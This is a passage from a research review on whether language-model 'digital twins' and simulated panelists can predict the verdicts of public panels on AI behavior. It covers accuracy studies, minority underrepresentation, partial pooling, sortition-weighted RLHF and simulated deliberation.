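The most thorough test on new questions comes from Columbia University and builds on Twin-2K-500, the dataset that Ye and colleagues also used and that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Database Report*. In early 2025, its 2,058 participants answered 500 questions over three sessions, covering demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences, and well-known experiments on biases. About two weeks later, they repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth session to measure retest consistency. The four sessions took the average person almost two and a half hours. Early twins built from these data matched about 72% of the answers withheld from their records, or 88% after normalizing.

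Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) then tested those twins on new studies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 further studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The topics ranged from hiring algorithms and online privacy to luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. The team preregistered the studies, which means they fixed and published the measures in advance. For each of the 164 outcomes, they compared a person's answer with that of a twin built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the person's full record.

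| What the prediction drew on | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here includes partial credit, which is why random answers score so well. On a seven-point scale, the twins missed by about 1.5 points on average, and the model with no personal information by 1.6. The gain in accuracy from using the full record instead of demographics was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The gain in correlation was clearer, but a correlation of 0.2 is still weak.

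An example from Peng and colleagues shows how the full record could improve the correlation but not the accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control as 2 and 4. The personas both answer 3, so each misses by one point. The twins answer 3 and 5, so each also misses by one point, but their answers put the two people in the right order. A developer with a few real answers to the same question could notice that the twins answer one point too high and correct them, but could not do this for a response that nobody has judged.

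The twins' averages were also off, by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations per outcome, which the researchers compare to the error from polling about ten people. For a response that 60% of members accept, an error that size would be about 17 points, so a simulated panel might report that 43% accept it. Adding more twins wouldn't fix this, because the error comes mostly from a bias they share.

The twins' answers leaned in favor of technology. Twins expressed more acceptance of algorithmic hiring than the people they represented, and rated targeted online advertising as less of an intrusion on their privacy. They also reported more trust in other people and more willingness to pay taxes for health care. A simulator that answers more favorably about technology than the public does is poorly suited to a panel on AI behavior, since it may approve of exactly the conduct that members would object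 to.

The twins' answers also stayed too close to the underlying model's. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, on a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from the real people's answers by 0.252, from the model's default answers by 0.175, and from the demographic personas' answers by 0.132. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites further evidence from Twin-2K-500 that a few profile facts predict twins' answers better than they predict the real people's.

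Correlations were lower for political outcomes, for questions about whether something was good or bad, and for questions where one answer would look more respectable than another. They were higher for questions about people's dealings with technology. A panel's verdicts involve all of these, so it isn't clear how accurate twins would be overall, but they seem unreliable for contested political cases. The twins were least accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people at either extreme of political views or religious attendance. The team looked for these patterns after seeing the data, so the patterns are less certain than the main results.

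### Whether better models or better records would help

Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, and varied how random the answers were. The highest correlation they got was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness turned off. Replacing the record with a summary a tenth as long made little difference.

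They also fitted a conventional statistical model to the full records. It had a big advantage over the twins because it trained on other people's real answers to the question it was predicting. The twins' correlation was about the same as the statistical model's with 180 such answers, which is impressive for a method that needs none. But even with 650 answers, the statistical model's correlation stayed below 0.29, so the records probably contain little that bears on these questions. Some of the remaining variation may come from people's own inconsistency.

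The Stanford twins did much better than personas, while the Columbia twins did barely better. The models differed, and so did the scoring, which matters because exact-match scoring reveals differences that partial credit shrinks. But the most likely explanation is that Stanford's records were closer to what it tested. Its best twins had other answers from the same survey to draw on, while Columbia's had to predict reactions to new material from personality scales and reasoning puzzles. Of the four tests, Stanford's study is closer to the one for a known member on a familiar kind of case, and Columbia's to the one for a known member on a new kind.

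If that's right, a panel should expect results like Columbia's whenever new cases don't resemble the ones on record, though no study has yet measured this with verdicts on AI behavior.

### Unusual people and later answers

Test results can also look better than they should because most people are near the middle. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. For comparison, they ran the models without the posts and drew answers from the general population's distribution. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and longer samples of text didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did best on people with trait scores near the middle. For people with very high or very low scores, predictions often stayed near the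 center, or were good at one end of a trait and poor at the other.

The models (GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) are well behind current ones, so the figures are probably out of date, but the method is still useful. For a panel, the equivalent would be to measure the simulator's accuracy separately for the strictest and most lenient members, because a simulator that treats everyone as moderately strict will have a low average error but be wrong about those members.

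The relevance of a person's earlier answers seems to matter more than their number. When Zhang and Ma built twins to answer a personality questionnaire, a subset of each person's earlier answers that were closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the full record, and both worked better than demographics. Even then, for more than half of the questions, the strength of the connection between the answer and the trait it was meant to measure differed significantly between twins and people. A twin's total score for a trait such as openness therefore doesn't measure quite the same thing as a person's. A developer who scores simulated panelists on "permissiveness" or "caution" could run into the same problem.

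*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, a Dutch study, is the strictest test of whether simulated panelists can predict people's later answers. On the survey's recurring questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% when it also had a profile and the earlier answers most similar in meaning to the question. The best result from any model was 53.6%. The gains are small but real, and looking up similar past answers was the most useful part of the design.

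The researchers then clustered the real respondents and the twins separately by their answers and compared the clusters. Agreement was no better than chance in most versions and still low in the best one, which suggests that simulated verdicts are a poor way to find blocs of like-minded members. The twins were about equally reliable across sexes, age groups and types of household, but they were least reliable for people with rare combinations of answers, a weakness that a developer who checked only age and sex would have missed.

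Simulated panelists did well on political questions in the Dutch data and badly in the Columbia data. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Dutch result is about how closely the distribution of simulated answers matched the real one, while the Columbia result is about how well the simulations predicted which person gave which answer.

### Judgments about how people should behave

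None of these studies tests exactly the question a panel answers, which is whether some conduct was acceptable. Law has long been concerned with that question, because courts often have to decide what a reasonable person would do or understand. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether language models reproduce ordinary people's judgments in three published experiments, on carelessness, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

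In all three, the models followed the pattern of lay judgment where it departs from what legal textbooks suggest. When judging carelessness, people give more weight to whether most others behave the same way than to the costs and benefits of taking more care, and the models did too. People think a lie about an important detail of a transaction affects the victim more than a lie about its basic nature, yet undermines consent less. The models reproduced both judgments. Like consumers, they also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair.

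The design deals with two ways a model could get the right answer for the wrong reason. The model might recite legal doctrine, but here the doctrine implies the opposite answer. It might also infer which answer the experimenter wants by comparing two versions of a story, so Arbel gave each version to a separate session with no memory of the others, much as an experimenter assigns people to conditions at random. The published experiments may still have been in the models' training data, though the scenarios are less likely to have been widely copied than the doctrine.

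Arbel's results are much more encouraging about models' ability to predict what matters to people than how much it matters. The models exaggerated some effects and understated others. If a policy's medical answer omits a warning, for example, a model might correctly predict that members would mind, but not whether 55% or 85% of them would reject the answer, and the label usually depends on that percentage. The experiments also studied people in general and didn't compare simulated decisions with those of particular people. They therefore lend some support to predicting what influences a panel, but none to predicting how Ana would vote.

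### Keeping the answers out of the test

Leakage happens when information about the right answers reaches a model before the test. Published surveys and famous experiments are widely available online, so a model may have been trained on the results. People tend to stay with whatever option they start with. Columbia's twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but didn't show it in a newly designed one, which hints at leakage.

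Models also have knowledge that the people they simulate lack. Zhang and Ma asked their twins how many countries there are in Africa, a standard question that is supposed to show how an arbitrary number sways people's guesses. Twins built on one model gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of cases. This is a problem when a panel judges responses that are confident and wrong. Real members may accept a plausible mistake about drug doses that their twins would reject. The twins' verdicts might be better for training, but they don't predict what the members would decide, and the developer ought to know whether the simulator is supplying such verdicts or predictions of the members' decisions.

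The cleanest protection is to make predictions before the answers exist. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did this with an annual survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues built a simulated respondent for each of 1,271 people from the 2025 survey, using 258 answers per person, and had GPT-4.1 answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. They registered the predictions in July 2026, before the survey went out to residents, 1,161 of whom answered it.

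| What the simulation had to rank the 22 questions by | Rank correlation with the real survey | Same, between two random halves of the real sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| How much people's answers vary | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

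The right-hand column shows how much agreement to expect from a second group of real people. Conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly local questions that even samples of real people produced different rankings. The halves of the real sample agreed almost perfectly about which questions divide people, but the simulation could barely identify those questions. Fine-tuning it on the previous year's survey raised its score only to 0.44. A developer who used the simulation to find out which new cases are contested would be relying on this weaker ability.

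The simulation predicted averages well with no existing answers to copy, with a median error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some errors were large. It predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, and the real figure was 37.5%. Because the 2026 survey drew a new sample, the study does not test whether each simulated respondent matched the person it was based on.

A panel has an advantage here over survey researchers, because its cases can be new and private. Leakage is more likely to come from the panel's own records, through cases that share a prompt. *Necessary for What?* (2026) guards against a similar problem in surveys. It gives the model eight of a person's other answers, chosen by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on what those answers were. In one of its two surveys, the rule also excludes every question from the same family as the one to predict. A panel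 could treat all responses to one prompt as a family or, for the harder tests, all responses on one topic.

### A minimal validation protocol

A panel of 100 can test its simulator using less than an hour of each member's time. No study has established the right numbers for such a test, so the numbers below are reasonable starting points.

1. Leave 20 members out of all fitting. The simulator gets only what it would have for a newcomer, such as a questionnaire or a handful of verdicts.
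2. Freeze the simulator, including the prompt and the underlying model, and only then write 40 test cases. Half should be of kinds the panel has judged before, and half should come from topics that appear nowhere in its records. Use responses from the policy in training for some of each.
3. Store the predicted probabilities for every member and case before anybody judges them, along with the planned analysis and the scores that would count as a pass.
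4. Have all 100 members judge all 40 cases alone, then have them judge ten of the cases again two weeks later. (Verdicts reached after discussion need a separate test.)
5. Run every baseline on the same cases, including the simulator with another member's record in place of the right one.
6. Report accuracy, retest consistency, correlation, Brier score and panel-level error separately for each of the four tests. Within each, show the contested cases, the main groups on the panel, and the members who dissent most often.

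This takes 4,000 verdicts plus 1,000 repeats, or 50 minutes per member at a minute each, and is enough to detect fairly small effects. If a member's own twin and another member's twin disagree on a fifth of the verdicts, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about ±1.4 points over all 4,000, and somewhat more in practice because verdicts on the same case are related. A correlation from a single case is too noisy to judge, since with 100 members a true value of zero will often come out at 0.1 or more by chance. Averaging over the 20 cases in each half reduces that noise to about 0.02.

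The results for left-out members will be less precise, because 20 people judging 20 cases give only 400 verdicts. A developer who expects high turnover should leave out more members.

How the developer may use the simulator depends on which comparisons it wins. If a member's own twin clearly beats another member's twin on new topics, there is a case for using individual predictions. If it wins only on familiar topics, the developer should limit individual predictions to those. If the simulator predicts the panel's split accurately but doesn't predict their individual differences, the developer can still use it to forecast the split, but shouldn't treat its output as 100 separate votes. A pass applies only to the model and the kinds of case tested, so the developer has to rerun the test after upgrading the underlying model or once the policy's responses no longer resemble the ones the members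 saw.

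## Whose views drop out

A simulator can score well on average while its errors fall on the same few people every time. Suppose one person in ten belongs to a strict religious community, and nearly all of them would reject a response that helps somebody plan to leave their religion, yet the training label for that response is "accept". Perhaps nobody from the community joined the panel, or those who did judged so few cases that the simulator predicts close to average verdicts for them. The simulator may be a language model that assigned them all the answer typical of religious people in its training text. Or it may have predicted every one of their rejections correctly, but the majority outvoted them 90–10.

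The four situations share a label but need different remedies. For example, collecting more verdicts from each member won't help people who aren't on the panel, and people who lose the vote would still lose it if the simulator were perfect.

### People who never joined the panel

Chance alone can keep a small group off a panel. A group that makes up 1% of the public has a 37% chance (0.99 to the hundredth power) of having nobody on a random panel of 100. For a group of 3%, the chance is 5%. Real panels leave out more people than chance would, because some people refuse to take part and others can't, such as those who didn't read English in OpenAI's study. Quotas help, but organizers usually set them for one attribute at a time, so a panel can have the right number of people under 30 and the right number of devout people but no devout people under 30.

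A developer might want to fill such gaps with a language model's estimates. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what share of a group would object to a piece of text. One of their datasets, DICES, has more than 100 safety ratings for each chatbot conversation. On this dataset, the tested model's error rose steadily as groups became more specific, and generally rose as they became rarer. The groups most likely to be missing from a panel are therefore the ones whose views a model estimates worst.

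The same study has a more favorable result for larger groups. On toxic comments, a single model estimate of how women would judge a comment was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. If a panel has only one or two members from a large group, a model may estimate that group's average better than they do. But an average of so few ratings is imprecise. When a group splits 60–40, the average of three to five random members is typically off by 22 to 28 points. Human estimators did significantly better than most of the models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's judgments of each comment would differ.

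### Members with few recorded verdicts

Imagine a panel member named Ruth who accepts 30% of responses about religion, while the average member accepts 60%. The developer sees only her recorded verdicts, and a short record is noisy. A sensible estimate of her true rate is therefore a mixture:

w × (her recorded rate) + (1 − w) × (the panel's average rate)

To choose w, write σ² for the noise variance of a single verdict and τ² for the variance of members' true rates around the panel's average. Ruth's recorded rate over n verdicts has a noise variance of σ²/n. For a randomly chosen member, the expected squared error of the mixture is

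w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

The first term is the error from trusting a noisy record, and the second is the error from treating the member as average. The sum is smallest when wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Statisticians call this partial pooling. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) explain in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that the method pulls an individual estimate further toward the overall one when the individual estimate is more uncertain. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, derive the same weight with an extra setting that multiplies the variance ratio, which lets a researcher pool more or less strongly.

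A variance ratio of 20 is plausible here. It is roughly what you get if members' acceptance rates average 60% and have a standard deviation of 11 points. The formula then gives these predictions for Ruth, averaged over the luck of which verdicts are in her record:

| Ruth's recorded verdicts | Weight on her own record | Predicted acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 54% |
| 20 | 50% | 45% |
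| 50 | 71% | 39% |
| 180 | 90% | 33% |

With 20 verdicts from the panelist, the method moves its estimate of her views halfway to the average. With only five, it estimates that she is more likely to accept a response than to reject it. The penalty on personal weights in a low-rank reward model has much the same effect, though the formula is only approximate there.

With 20 verdicts per member and this variance ratio, pooling halves the average squared error, but the benefit goes to members whose true rates are near the average. For a member whose true rate is a distance d from the average, the squared error is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²d². At w = ½, this is worse than no pooling when d is more than about 1.7 standard deviations, which is true of 8% of members if their rates follow a bell curve. Ruth is one of them, and pooling raises her typical error from about 11 points to 16. A developer who picks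 the method with the best average accuracy will choose pooling, even though it makes estimates for the panel's most unusual members less accurate.

Fitting a separate model to each person can also make predictions worse. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) tried this with annotators who had labeled very different amounts of text. Many of the separate models performed poorly, and together they predicted the majority label worse than one ordinary model did.

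A compromise is to pull the prediction for Ruth toward the average of similar members instead of the average of the whole panel. If devout members accept 35% of these responses on average, the prediction for her stays between 30% and 35% however short her record is. This requires the organizer to have asked about religion, and it shifts the problem to a devout member who accepts 70%, because the method now pulls the prediction for that member toward 35%.

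Rare tastes are also hard to learn because the shared parts of a reward model are fitted mostly to common ones. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this on PersonalLLM's simulated users. They defined the minority as the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among the others.

| Training method | Accuracy for minority users | Accuracy for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
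| One score for everybody | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| GPO, a personalized method | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| P-RLHF, another personalized method | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% |
| Further training on minority data alone | 86.7% | 74.5% |

GPO's accuracy for minority users was well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it mostly predicted the opposite of what they preferred. The last row shows that the data contained enough information to predict their preferences much better. To use that information, PAFO trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's scores for that specialist's group. It needs group labels only during training. The single model recovered less than a third of the specialist's gain over P-RLHF, without making predictions for the majority worse.

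The one comparable result on real people is more reassuring. On PRISM, *P-GenRM* (2026) reached 65.3% accuracy overall and 65.2% when every group counted equally regardless of size, so it was about as accurate for small groups as for large ones. But Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights added nothing on PRISM, so equal accuracy might only mean that the model relies on qualities nearly everybody likes.

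### Language models that give a group's typical answer

A language model can predict what Ruth would say without seeing any of her verdicts. The risk is that it will base its answer on whatever its training text contains about people like her. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied this in *Large language models that replace human participants*, using 3,200 people, 16 identities (such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision) and four language models. Some people answered open-ended questions as themselves, and others answered while imitating a group they didn't belong to. The researchers compared the models' answers with both.

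For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers, which the study calls misportrayal. When the question was what it is like to have a given identity in America, this happened for people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models, six measures of similarity) and for non-binary people in 16. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to the training text. Most writing online doesn't state its author's identity, so text that mentions a group is often about its members rather than by them.

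They also found flattening, meaning that a model's answers for a group vary less than the group members' own answers. This held for all four models and nearly every measure. In 100 answers written as members of one group, the GPT models tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Training rewards the most likely continuation of a text, so models seldom produce less likely ones. When the researchers raised the setting that controls randomness, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought answers closer to members' own but did not remove the problem.

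The study tested models from 2023. It found no misportrayal when the task was to judge whether comments were toxic, a task in which identity made little difference to the answers. Panel verdicts look more like those judgments than like essays about one's life, so misportrayal may be milder on a panel, but flattening appeared on every kind of question.

Newer models still understate the variety of views within groups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, gave 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from two national surveys. Each persona had a sex, age, education, region and short life story, and had to choose between two positions on each question. Most of the results come from GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model.

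The share of personas choosing a position differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. For example, all the personas preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real people. For three environmental questions, the researchers also used the original questionnaire, in which respondents name their top two from eight or nine options. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

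On the question with nine options, people matched on four demographic facts picked the same two policies 3.7% of the time. Nine options make 36 possible pairs, so people picking at random would agree about 3% of the time. Knowing that two people share those four facts is therefore almost no help in predicting whether they would pick the same policies, yet the personas answered as if the facts determined the choice.

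They also got the differences between groups wrong. When the survey showed one group favoring a position more than another, the personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51, and tied in ten, which is no better than chance. Where the real difference was more than five points, they matched the direction in 14 of 39 comparisons and reversed it in 19. For example, personas over 60 were the age group least in favor of stricter environmental penalties, while real people over 60 were more in favor than those under 30. None of the other five models matched the direction in a majority of comparisons either. A developer who used such personas to check whether a response offends older people could easily conclude that it offends younger people instead.

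Part of the problem may come from instruction tuning, which *SimBench* found to hurt predictions on divided questions. It compared 13 models before and after tuning and sorted the questions by entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly. Tuning improved predictions by as much as 40 points where people agreed, but the gain shrank steadily as they became more divided and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76–24 on a yes-or-no question.

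*SimBench* also measured how much the score fell when a model had to simulate a particular group instead of the whole population:

| Group defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

These losses are close to a worst case, because the questions were those on which groups differ most. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the order of the losses matters for panels, because many of the contested cases are about religion and politics. The Columbia mega-study similarly found its twins least accurate for people at the extremes of political views and religious attendance.

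On chatbot safety, the subject closest to a panel's, models do much better at predicting the ratings of the whole pool. The five best models in *SimBench* scored between 75 and 80 out of 100 on DICES, the same ratings on which Amin and colleagues found that errors grew for narrower groups. So a model may predict a panel's overall split on safety quite well and still be wrong about who is on each side.

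### When the majority outvotes a minority

A minority can be outvoted even when every member's judgments are predicted perfectly. If a developer fits one reward model to everybody, the model averages their preferences, and the majority counts for more. Suppose 80 members choose response A over B with a probability of 90%, and 20 members do so with a probability of 10%. The pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which is 16 points too low for the majority and 64 points too high for the minority. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) makes the general point that a single shared preference always fits the smaller of two opposed groups worse.

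Modeling members individually removes this error from the predictions, but a majority vote among the models still picks A. In the other three problems, the developer is wrong about what the public thinks because people are missing or the simulator misjudges them. This problem can remain even when the developer is right about what everybody thinks, because the developer has chosen a rule under which the minority loses. Somebody has to lose a contested case, but the rule becomes hard to defend when the same people lose every time, or when they are the ones the response affects.

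*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training the policy for the worst-off group rather than for the average. This protects minorities, but someone has to define the groups, and if a group is small enough, a few members can block a response that everybody else wants.

Another option is to give more say to the people a text is about. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model for offensive text that predicts each rater's judgment and which group the text targets, then estimates how members of that group would rate it. It predicted individual ratings 22% better than the baseline. It is fairly clear whose judgment should count most for a slur, but not for a response that helps somebody leave their religion, because both the devout members and the person who wants to leave have a stake. Few people who want to leave would say so on a panel questionnaire.

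### What each remedy can reach

Most proposed remedies address only one or two of the four causes.

| Remedy | Missing from the panel | Few verdicts | Typical answers | Outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer data on each member | no | yes | partly | no |
| Error reports by subgroup | no | reveal it | reveal it | only if they also track who loses |
| Reweighting to match the public | only if the group has some members | a little | no | a little |
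| A different voting rule | no | no | no | yes |

**Richer individual data.** Under the pooling formula, Ruth's own record gets 90% of the weight after 180 verdicts if the variance ratio is 20. At a minute per verdict, that takes three hours. If the organizer picks cases on which members differ more, so that the ratio falls to 5, 45 verdicts are enough. The organizer could also ask for extra verdicts only from members whose first answers are far from the average, since those are the members pooling hurts.

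Language models default less to the typical answer when they have real information about a person. Interviews and survey answers closed a median of about half the gap between personas and people on the Stanford team's measures of distortion. Made-up detail didn't help Jang and colleagues' personas, whose average error per question was 31 points with invented life stories and 30 with only the demographic facts. A few real facts aren't enough for accurate estimates. The team built simulated respondents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of 498 people in a South Korean poll on nuclear reactors. The models usually identified which of two clearly different groups was more in favor, but their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model.

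**Error reports by subgroup.** Average accuracy can hide a group that the simulator gets wrong, so *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) reports accuracy for each user as well as overall. Such reports don't correct errors, but they help identify the cause. If errors for a group shrink as its members judge more cases, their records were too short. If the simulated verdicts within the group vary less than the real ones, the simulator is giving typical answers. If the predictions are right but the final labels keep going against the group, the cause is the voting rule. Reports on panel members can't show anything about people who aren't on the panel.

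Small groups make the reports imprecise. If eight members each judge 40 test cases, they give 320 verdicts, and at 80% accuracy the margin of error is more than 4 percentage points in either direction. The choice of groups also matters. A report by age and gender would cover the two categories on which *SimBench* found the smallest losses. Plotting each member's accuracy against how often others share their verdicts, as Zhao and colleagues do, is safer because nobody has to decide beforehand which groups to check. A flat line means the simulator predicts unusual members as well as typical ones.

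**Reweighting.** If 10% of the public belongs to a group but only 2 of 100 panel members do, the developer can count each of those two members' judgments about five times. This corrects the group's share of the vote, but two people then stand in for the whole group. If the group splits 60–40 on a response, the average of two random members typically differs from the group's average by 35 points. Reweighting also can't represent a group that has no members on the panel.

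When Jang and colleagues weighted their personas to match the real survey's mix of sex, age, education and region, the average error on the environmental questions fell only from 25.0 to 24.2 points. Giving minority data more weight during training worked a little better in Zhao and colleagues' PersonalLLM results, but on a second dataset it raised accuracy for the minority by 3 points and lowered it for the majority by 2.

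### A test of sortition

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) is the most developed attempt to make recorded judgments match the public. Many citizens' assemblies choose their members by sortition, a lottery among volunteers that has to satisfy quotas. The paper applies sortition to PRISM, whose raters come from many countries, to get a panel that resembles American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Of the lotteries that satisfy the quotas, the algorithm picks the one that gives the rater least likely to be chosen the highest possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 raters.

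They trained models in two ways. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and uses only its 5,737 comparisons. The Soft Panel method keeps all 57,750 comparisons and weights each rater by the chance of being drawn. The two have the same aim on average. If rater i's average loss is L_i and their chance of selection is π_i, then the rater contributes L_i/145 to the training loss whenever the lottery picks them, so the expected loss over all possible panels is

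(π_1 L_1 + ... + π_n L_n) / 145

which is exactly the Soft Panel's loss.

The team tested the models on the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, which about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. They generated 40 questions for each principle and had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers by how well they followed it. The Hard Panel model ranked first. A model trained only on the 230 raters that PRISM marks as representative of the United States ranked second, the Soft Panel model third, and a model trained on all raters without weights fourth. The order was the same for all three sizes of Llama model. At the largest size, the Hard Panel model's answer beat the unweighted model's 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel model's answer did 52.0% of the time.

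The gap between those two figures is hard to attribute to representation, because both methods aim at the same mix of people. The researchers drew only one Hard Panel, so it may have been a lucky draw. They also trained its model on each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the unweighted model. This extra repetition is a less likely explanation, because training for fewer steps left the ranking unchanged and the gaps only slightly smaller. Drawing and training on several panels would show how much was luck. Representation may not be the only source of the Soft Panel's 2-point gain either, since that method also stops raters who made many comparisons from counting more than others.

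We can also learn little about minorities from the test. An AI model judges how well another model follows principles that a broad American public supported, and the score could rise while a group does worse by its own standards. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Their list includes religious affiliation but neither religious practice nor politics, so a panel could fill every quota with people who rarely worship and all vote the same way.

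## Simulating deliberation and changes of mind

Nearly all the answers simulators have had to predict so far came from people who judged alone and on first reading. Many public panels, however, read briefing material, question experts and argue in small groups before giving the verdict that counts. A simulator can predict a member's first reaction well and still be wrong about that later verdict. Language models made to act out the discussion have so far been poor guides to how real people change their minds.

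### First and considered verdicts

In 2023 Meta held a public forum on chatbots with Stanford University. One question was whether a chatbot may give answers that some people find offensive. People who didn't use chatbots were much less in favor than people who did. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed after discussion, because both groups moved toward each other. A simulator trained only on their opening answers would have overstated how far apart the two groups ended up.

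The forum used deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin originated. Members of a random, representative sample answer some questions, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the same questions again. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the changes in their answers as the conclusions the public would reach if people could become more informed and engaged. According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's leaflet *Deliberative Polling®*, an ordinary poll captures "surface impressions" because most people have little reason to spend time studying a public issue.

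A panel's authority often rests on its considered verdict rather than its members' first reactions, which a developer can get cheaply from an online survey. It makes sense to bring a hundred people together for a weekend, and to let them overrule the company's own staff, because they have looked into the matter. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* brought together 503 people in India and the United States, and the companies involved wanted their "considered feedback".

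Considered verdicts also have drawbacks. Whoever chooses the briefing material can influence them, and after a weekend of study the members know more than the public they represent. For some questions, such as whether a chatbot's tone is irritating, members' first reactions may be the better guide, since users won't be briefed. But a developer needs to know whether a simulator predicts first reactions or considered verdicts before citing the panel's authority for its predictions.

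### Learning from verdicts given after discussion

One way to predict considered verdicts is to record them from real members and train the simulator on them. Everything in the earlier sections about reward models and twins still applies, with considered verdicts as the labels. But deliberation is slow, whereas a member can give 50 first verdicts in under an hour. The part of Meta's forum that dealt with chatbots supplied 34 proposals to a later study, a small number for an event of that size.

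A developer could stretch the considered verdicts by learning how members' minds change. Let p be the share who accept a response at first, a the share of those who still accept it after discussion, and b the share of first rejecters who come round. Then

considered share = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose that after discussion, 80% of the members who first accepted a response still accept it (a), and 10% of those who first rejected it now accept it (b). Acceptance would then fall from 70% to 59% for one response, and from 55% to 48.5% for another, which reverses the majority. The developer would estimate a and b from the cases the panel discussed and apply them to the rest. Both rates depend on the arguments members hear, so rates learned from discussions of offensive jokes may be useless for medical advice. Nobody seems to have tested the method on verdicts about AI.

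Some of the apparent changes of mind would also be noise. The Stanford participants changed about one survey answer in five within two weeks, without any discussion. The developer therefore needs some members to judge the same cases twice without discussing them in between. It also helps to ask three times. openDemocracy explains that comparing the first and last questionnaires of a deliberative poll estimates the effect of the whole process, including what people learn before the deliberative weekend, while comparing the middle and last questionnaires isolates the effect of the weekend itself.

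### Simulated discussions and the sealed monologue

The other way is to have language models hold the discussion. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about this in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They simulated debates between Republicans and Democrats on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, sometimes adding an agent told only that it was an American. The partisans drifted toward this default agent's views even when it was absent from the debate. Simulated Republicans who talked only to each other became more moderate, whereas like-minded people in a study in England became more extreme.

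To test whether the underlying model caused the drift, the team retrained it on 2,000 answers written in the voice of a partisan. The agents kept their life stories but now drifted toward the partisan's views. The models, such as GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, are long out of date, so the size of the drift is weak evidence about current ones.

In the KAIST study, Jang and colleagues ran a similar debate with six newer models and added an important control. Their personas had already given far too uniform answers to survey questions. Each room had six agents, three on each side of a policy question. The debate lasted three rounds, and each agent spoke once per round and could read everything said before. The agents also answered a private survey before the debate and after every round.

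The transcripts look like deliberation. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides. Agents in the main model's rooms responded to one another more as the rounds went on, and the average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 by the end.

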